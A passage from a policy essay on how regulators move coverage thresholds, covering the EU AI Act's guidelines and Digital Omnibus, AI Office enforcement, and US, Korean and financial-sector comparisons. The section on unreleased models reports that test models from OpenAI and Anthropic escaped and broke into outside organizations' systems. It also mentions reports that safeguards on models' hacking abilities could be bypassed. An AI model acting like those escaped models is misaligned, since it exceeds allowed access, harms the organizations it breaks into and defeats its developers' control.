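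The rule for companies that modify someone else's model changed even more. Such a company can become the legal "provider" of the new version, with duties of its own. In the draft, this happened when the modification used more than a third of a fixed compute threshold. The final guidelines set the limit at a third of the compute that went into the original model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) treats the one-third rule as unchanged, but the new base makes a large difference.

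Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The draft would have made the start-up a provider after about 70 billion tokens of further training, while the final rule allows it up to 5 trillion. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit rises from about 1.4 trillion tokens to 5.2 trillion.

Under the relative rule, modifiers can use more compute without becoming providers as original models grow, whereas a fixed limit would have caught more of them every year. The Commission left the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold unchanged, and it still expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute for each modification. If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the limit is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The final rule would be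 stricter than the draft only in unusual cases. For example, if the Commission designated a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as posing systemic risk, the limit for modifying it would be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP instead of the draft's 3 × 10²⁴.

The Commission also largely fixed a problem that industry had complained about. Under the draft, a company that added 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ would have pushed the total past 10²⁵ and taken on the systemic-risk duties. Under the final rule, the company normally wouldn't become a provider, because its modification used less than a third of the original compute.

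The guidelines are less favorable to developers who argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses no systemic risk. The Commission accepts that the standard for the "most advanced" models rises over time, which should help developers of older or middling models. But it won't accept safety measures as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk tier, and the heavier duties continue while it considers the developer's case. A developer that succeeds must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

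The best evidence of mission creep in the guidelines is that developers that don't follow the code of practice will have to report their alternative measures to the AI Office. Independent experts drafted the code, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't follow it may also face more requests for information. Orrick pointed out that the Commission gave no legal basis for expecting these reports when the Office hasn't asked for them. A company could presumably wait to be asked, but it would then have to expect more questions.

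The Commission made all these choices itself, after a month of public consultation and a presentation to the member states, and it can revise them the same way. That ease of revision is a fair reason for concern, even though the Commission has so far used it mostly to narrow its oversight.

### A larger job, by vote of Parliament and the Council

The AI Office's biggest gain came from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which took effect on July 27, 2026. The Office already monitored AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. The Omnibus made the Office solely responsible for supervising these systems and those whose model comes from a different company in the same group.

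It also gave the Office responsibility for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These systems don't have to use a general-purpose model, so the Office could end up supervising the ranking algorithm of a large shopping site, which has little to do with frontier AI.

Legislators left national authorities in charge of some AI systems, including those in regulated products such as medical devices, those for critical infrastructure and the courts, and some provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. National authorities also still supervise most businesses that use AI systems without providing them.

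For the systems it took over, the Office gained the power to enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also fine companies, and charge them up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day they refuse to cooperate. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the Office doesn't profit from them directly, but it can reclaim its costs from companies that break the rules, which gives it a modest financial reason to find violations. Legislators also called for "adequate resources" for the Office, but made this subject to the normal budget procedure. Officials who want a bigger budget therefore have little to gain from the change, because a unit that had 36 people when enforcement began has received more work without any guarantee of more staff.

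None of this added a model to the systemic-risk tier. Most of the transferred work came from national regulators, and companies would have had the same duties under either supervisor.

Other parts of the same regulation reduced or postponed what the Act requires. Legislators moved the start of duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education from August 2026 to December 2027, and set an August 2028 start for high-risk systems in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet appointed their authorities. Legislators also removed most AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope and narrowed the definition of a safety component. However, they added a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

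Two changes to the Commission's powers are evidence against steady growth. Legislators removed its power to give the code of practice general validity across the EU, on the grounds that the codes have limited legal effect and don't need such approval. They also gave it a new power that it can use only to reduce duties. By August 2027, it must adopt delegated acts specifying where high-risk duties may be relaxed because other product laws already give equal protection.

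A regulator needs someone else's agreement to gain powers by vote, but not to expand its own powers. Parliament adopted its position on June 16 and the Council approved the text on June 29, and either could have insisted on dropping the article about the AI Office. They could also write exceptions, cut other powers in the same text and add procedural protections for companies. Voters can remove the politicians responsible. If the Commission had enlarged the Office's remit through its guidelines, companies would have had to go to court to stop it.

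The Commission proposed the Omnibus, and it is normally the only institution that can propose an EU law. It can therefore draft the laws that set its own powers, an advantage most regulators lack, though others can amend the drafts. Parliament and the Council wrote that central supervision would make enforcement more coherent. That is sensible, since one office can examine a chatbot and its model together more easily than 27 countries can, but a regulator trying to expand would give the same reason. Because Parliament and the Council voted for the Omnibus, it is weak evidence that the Commission extends its own powers, but reasonable evidence that the Commission is willing to ask for more.

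### The first requests for information

The Commission depended largely on companies' goodwill until August 2026, when its enforcement power began on a schedule that legislators had set two years earlier. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission didn't name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Office had not written to every provider because it was already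 in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had only 12 developers with models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so dozens of requests probably reached some companies in the lower tier. Those companies already had duties under the Act, and asking whether they comply is an ordinary use of a power the Act gives the Commission. The requests didn't change which companies the Act covers or what the Commission can regulate.

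The Commission spoke more aggressively than it acted. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, because legislators had just postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

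By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report.

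### Does the Act reach a model before its release?

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered the systems of outside organizations. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the OpenAI incident. If the Act applies only to models on the market, it does not require the developer of such a model to assess or reduce the model's systemic risks.

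The argument that the Act does not cover models before release starts with its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before release. Legislators added in a recital that the duties should apply once a model is on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers rely on the research exemption to argue that testing is beyond the Commission's reach. The exemption also has a practical purpose, because laboratories train many experimental models that never become products, and a full risk assessment for each would take a lot of work.

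Supporters of coverage can point to the same recital, where legislators wrote that systemic-risk models should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". Just before that, they wrote that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it uses the model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The law firm Weil concludes that models in purely internal use are generally outside the Act, but only if they meet both conditions.

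The Act's timetable also suggests that it applies to some models before their release, because a developer's duty to notify the Commission can begin before training has finished. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and it expects developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from then on. Opponents can reply that notification only prepares the regulator for a coming product, and that a developer may have no further duties until that product exists.

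Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Apollo is especially concerned about companies using such models to automate AI research. The full memorandum, Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), sets out four ways to read Article 2 as covering internal deployment, then tests them against the exemptions, including one for scientific research. Andrš likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

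Neither side has a complete answer, partly because "unreleased" describes several situations. The argument for coverage is strongest when the unreleased model is a new version of one already on sale. The Commission treats everything a developer builds on the same large pre-training run as a single model, so it could argue that the model is already on the market. The argument is weaker but still plausible when a company uses an unreleased model to write much of the code for a paid service, because the model might be essential to that service.

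The Act is hardest to apply to a model from a new pre-training run that has only undergone tests. The word "always" in the recital seems to support covering it, but recitals guide the interpretation of a law and can't override its articles. Article 2 exempts testing, but not testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's systems has certainly affected the real world. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which fits an accidental break-in poorly.

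The Commission had an earlier opportunity to extend its oversight to models before their release. In questions and answers published with the code of practice, it promised that the AI Office would clarify developers' obligations before release. The law firm Orrick found no significant explanation in the guidelines that followed. The guidelines added internal use to the examples of placing a model on the market, but the conditions under which it counts came from the legislators' recital.

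As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no decision that an unreleased model had breached the Act. Its questions about security don't settle whether the Act covers such models, since OpenAI and Anthropic also have models on the market and owe duties for those. If the Commission did fine a company over an unreleased model, the Court of Justice would probably have to decide whether the Act allowed it. Applying the Act to unreleased models would bring in more models but few new developers, because most laboratories with powerful unreleased models already sell others.

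### Which of these changes the critics foresaw

In its guidelines, the Commission chose higher figures than those in its draft, though it could have kept the draft figures without a vote by anyone else. That fits poorly with the critics' main prediction, that officials would use their discretion to cover smaller developers. Dean Ball's narrower prediction about SB 1047, that official guidance would become binding in practice, has held up better. The pressure on companies that don't follow the EU's code of practice is a mild version of what he predicted.

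Ball also came closest to foreseeing the Omnibus, because in his story the legislature grants the regulator its largest new power. But his legislators are rewarding the regulator for helping teachers' unions and other influential groups, and there is no evidence that EU legislators had a similar reason to expand the AI Office's powers. Ball's legislators also give the regulator more staff, which EU legislators have not guaranteed the AI Office.

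Will Rinehart warned that a well-meaning agency can push the limits of its authority, as the FDA did with tobacco, and his warning best describes the dispute over unreleased models. The Commission has not gone as far as the FDA did. It has asked questions but has not publicly claimed authority over a model that was never released. If it does, the largest laboratories will be most affected, while the start-ups and academic groups that critics worried about gained the most from the changes to the guidelines.

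## What other regulators did with a movable line

The EU has only a short record with its movable AI threshold, and there is no record for SB 1047. Officials elsewhere have held similar powers over AI models, insurers, banks and online platforms, some for more than a decade. Some expanded their coverage, some narrowed it, and several did both.

### The placeholder that Commerce never replaced

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the US Secretary of Commerce unusually broad discretion. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary to consult three other departments and the Director of National Intelligence, define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and then update the definition regularly. It set no minimum training cost and didn't restrict whether updates could widen or narrow the definition.

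In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule that kept the order's placeholder of 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2024). The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced, exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It expected more companies to cross them as the technology advanced, but wrote that its updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time". At least on paper, officials saw the power to update as a way to restrain the growth that critics feared.

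The proposal narrowed the rule for clusters in one way and may have widened it in another. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) described as a higher threshold. But it also dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center, so linked machines in several buildings might have counted as one cluster.

The Bureau also asked for more information than the order had listed. The order named three kinds: training activities and their security, ownership and protection of the model's weights (its parameters), and the results of safety tests. In its proposed rule, the Bureau added a fourth, "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks, and attributed it to the order. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. These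 extensions of the Bureau's remit were modest, and none lowered the threshold for models.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule. Commerce never replaced the placeholder threshold of 10²⁶ in the almost fifteen months the order was in force. That is only weak evidence of restraint, because the Bureau believed the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and officials had little reason yet to raise or lower it.

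### The same number in a stricter rule

A week before the revocation, the Bureau issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10²⁶ operations. The law-firm summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes the requirement as applying to every destination unless an exception covered the export. Under Biden's order, a company that crossed 10²⁶ had to file reports, but under this rule it could need permission to send its own model abroad. The rule expanded regulation without changing the number, so a count of threshold changes would miss it.

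The Bureau did include a way for coverage to shrink. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the controls didn't apply to models with openly available weights, or to closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the best open model matched a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, any weaker closed model would need no license. The exemption would grow as open models improved, without a new decision by officials. Kumar and Manning add that the Bureau could have raised or lowered the threshold itself.

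Companies were to begin complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told officials not to enforce it. Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). A new administration and a powerful industry both wanted the rule withdrawn, so it's hard to say how much either contributed to the decision.

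The Bureau sent a final rule for the formal repeal to White House reviewers in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The original rule therefore remained law but was not enforced, leaving companies to make what the law firm Pillsbury calls risk-based decisions about compliance. Anyone reading only the legal text would have greatly overestimated how far the Bureau's control reached.

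### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The cabinet can change a decree without a vote in the National Assembly, so the government has more freedom to set the threshold than the European Commission does.

The only known use of the power so far was cautious. Korea's first decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU figure, and added conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. Officials said before the Act took effect that no model yet met the whole test. Because a model must also meet the other conditions, lowering the threshold would widen coverage less than under a test based on compute alone.

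The government has had this power for less than a year, so the decree shows only where officials chose to start. It is too early to tell whether they will keep widening their reach.

### Two models controlled by letter

In June 2026, the US government extended its reach over AI models without using a compute threshold. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to test models' hacking abilities through a classified process. The Director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing.

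Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that being labeled a covered model "isn't voluntary at all". A developer can calculate its own training compute but not the result of a classified test.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used a different power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Another company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

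Commerce based the letter on export law, which it had never applied in this way. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Kessler later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

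Commerce lifted the controls after about three weeks. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Officials thus obtained commitments that no compute threshold required.

Commerce's use of export law is the clearest AI example of officials stretching an existing power, and it resembles the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco. It doesn't fit the prediction about small developers well, since Commerce targeted two of the most capable models in the world over a specific security concern. The critics' proposed remedy, a compute threshold fixed by Congress, would not have stopped Commerce from using export law.

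The effects lasted longer than the letter. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now treat the voluntary program as compulsory because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different political position. The executive order's disclaimer didn't rule this out, because officials can use other laws to pressure a company.

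The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the unknowns. Conner also wrote the Center's paper, so the two are not independent evidence. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell whether officials are widening its coverage.

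### Four insurers and lenders, then none

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate individual companies, much as the Commission can designate individual AI models. Congress created the Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, in 2010. It can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision, by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The Council adopted numerical screens for choosing which companies to examine, beginning with $50 billion in assets, but used its judgment to make the final decision.

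The Council designated the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential that September, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. It designated no other nonbank under this power during the following decade, and all four designations had ended by October 2018.

MetLife challenged its designation in court, and in March 2016 a federal judge rescinded it, finding that the Council had departed from its own guidance without explanation and had ignored the costs to the company. The government appealed, but the case ended under the Trump administration in January 2018 without a ruling on the merits.

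The Council lifted GE Capital's designation in June 2016, while President Obama was still in office, because the company had sold businesses, cut its assets by more than half and come to rely less on short-term borrowing. The designation had worked as Congress intended, by giving the company a reason to become less dangerous.

The Council released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, after Trump's appointees had taken over. AIG had also shrunk considerably since its 2008 rescue, so politics wasn't the only reason. But the Council's guidance also changed with the party in power. In 2019 it made new designations harder, and in 2023, under President Biden, it removed many of those obstacles.

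Congress had also required the Council to review every nonbank designation at least once a year. The EU AI Act has no equivalent.

Some of the Council's designations did last. In 2012 it used a separate power to designate eight companies that process payments or clear trades, and it kept those designations when it released the insurers. The rest of the financial system visibly depends on these companies' services, which made supervising them easier to defend.

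#### The bank threshold that officials could have raised

The same 2010 law imposed stricter rules on banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. On the Council's recommendation, the Federal Reserve could have raised that threshold for some of the rules, but not lowered it. This resembles the one-way power that Anthropic suggested for SB 1047.

The general threshold stayed at $50 billion for almost eight years, although regulators and bankers widely agreed that it was too low. In May 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion where it saw a need. A power that only allows officials to raise a threshold prevents them from covering more banks by lowering it, but this one did little to get an outdated threshold updated.

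Raising a threshold can also go wrong. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review the next month that the lighter rules adopted after the 2018 law, along with weaker supervision, had contributed to the failure. Bad management and a run by depositors were more immediate causes, and it is uncertain whether the old rules would have saved the bank. Still, officials who raise an AI threshold will know from this case that they may be blamed if an exempted company fails.

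### Apple's iPad and the largest platforms

Two other EU laws are especially useful comparisons because the European Commission also administers them. The Digital Markets Act restricts how "gatekeepers", very large technology companies, run services that other businesses depend on. The law presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It also has tests for the company's size. The Commission can add a service that misses these thresholds after investigating it. In exceptional cases, it can also accept a company's argument that a service above them is not an important gateway.

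In September 2023 the Commission designated six gatekeepers, covering 22 of their services, and began investigating whether to add iPadOS, the operating system for Apple's tablets. iPadOS had about eleven times the required number of business users but too few ordinary users. The Commission designated it anyway in April 2024, reasoning that customers and businesses were locked in and that the number of users would probably rise.

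This decision widened the law's reach in just the way that critics of the AI Act fear. But the iPad had only narrowly missed one threshold, and because Apple was already a gatekeeper, the decision added a product but no new company. Over roughly the same period, the Commission declined to designate ten services that met the thresholds, including Gmail, Apple's iMessage and the social network X. In April 2025 it also ended the designation of Facebook Marketplace, which no longer had enough business users.

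In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gateways even though they didn't meet the numerical thresholds. So the record to the end of 2025 is mostly one of narrowing, with one clear exception and other possible ones still under investigation.

The Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content and other online risks, has a simpler test. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users take on its heaviest duties once the Commission designates them. The Commission named 19 services in April 2023 and, without changing the threshold, added six more by July 2024, including the shopping platforms Shein and Temu and several pornography sites.

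Officials still had some discretion over the count. Pornhub had reported about 33 million monthly EU users, but the Commission concluded that the true figure was above 45 million and designated it. An AI regulator could similarly reject a developer's estimate of its training compute.

The Commission charges the listed platforms for the cost of supervision, so it has some financial incentive to expand the list. But it can't lower the threshold to do so, because the law allows adjustments only to keep the threshold at 10 percent of the EU's population, and only after the population has changed by at least 5 percent. Platforms can also leave the list, as the pornography site Stripchat did in 2025 after its audience stayed below the threshold for a year.

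### Why some powers grew and others shrank

| Power | Decisions that widened coverage | Decisions that narrowed or ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 threshold, 2023–2025 | None | Revocation by a new president |
| AI Diffusion Rule, from January 2025 | One new licensing duty, with the threshold unchanged | Non-enforcement from May 2025 |
| South Korea's decree, from January 2026 | First threshold, set at 10²⁶ FLOP | None known |
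| Export controls by letter, June 2026 | One letter covering Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Lifted after about three weeks |
| Oversight Council's nonbank designations, from 2010 | Four, in 2013 and 2014 | Four, from 2016 to 2018 |
| US bank threshold, 2010–2018 | None | One increase, by Congress |
| Digital Markets Act, decisions departing from the thresholds, to October 2024 | One, for iPadOS | Ten services left out |
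| Digital Services Act list, to the end of 2025 | 25 designations under a fixed number | One removal, of Stripchat |

Changes of government explain much of the American retreat. A new president revoked one threshold, stopped enforcement of another and appointed officials who released insurers. The American cases are therefore a poor guide to Brussels, where a new Commission takes office every five years without the same sharp change of party, and to the next American administration, which could restore what this one abandoned.

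Vague criteria let a regulator include more companies at first, but they also make a designation easier to challenge in court. MetLife won because the Council had not followed its own guidance, whereas Amazon and the retailer Zalando both lost their challenges to being listed under the Digital Services Act, which uses a numerical test. But lawsuits are slow. MetLife waited fifteen months for its judgment, and Commerce had lifted its controls on Anthropic long before a court could settle whether they were lawful.

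Under the Digital Services Act, clear criteria did not stop the regulator's reach from growing, but they limited that growth to companies with a set number of users and let companies leave if they fell below it. A compute threshold offers less of a way out, because the compute used to train a model can't decrease afterward. The model stays covered unless someone raises the threshold or exempts the model.

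Lobbying helped large companies most. MetLife could pay for years of litigation, banks could persuade Congress, and Nvidia had access to the White House. Almost all the regulated companies in these cases were large, so the cases are a poor test of what happens when officials decide to cover a model made by a start-up or a group of volunteers.

These cases also can't show how often regulators widen their reach. They are here partly because they include both outcomes and partly because they are well known. Companies fought most of the decisions publicly, and a public fight makes a retreat more likely and more visible. A list like this one would miss an agency that lowered an obscure reporting threshold every few years without lawsuits or headlines.

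The sample would be too small to give a reliable base rate even if it were random. If three of eight randomly chosen powers had led to repeated widening, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 9 to 76 percent. The cases also aren't independent, since the Commission made the decisions under both EU platform laws and Commerce accounts for three of the American examples. Estimating a real base rate would mean listing every threshold that, for example, EU law let officials change between 2010 and 2020, including obscure ones, and counting how many moved in each direction.
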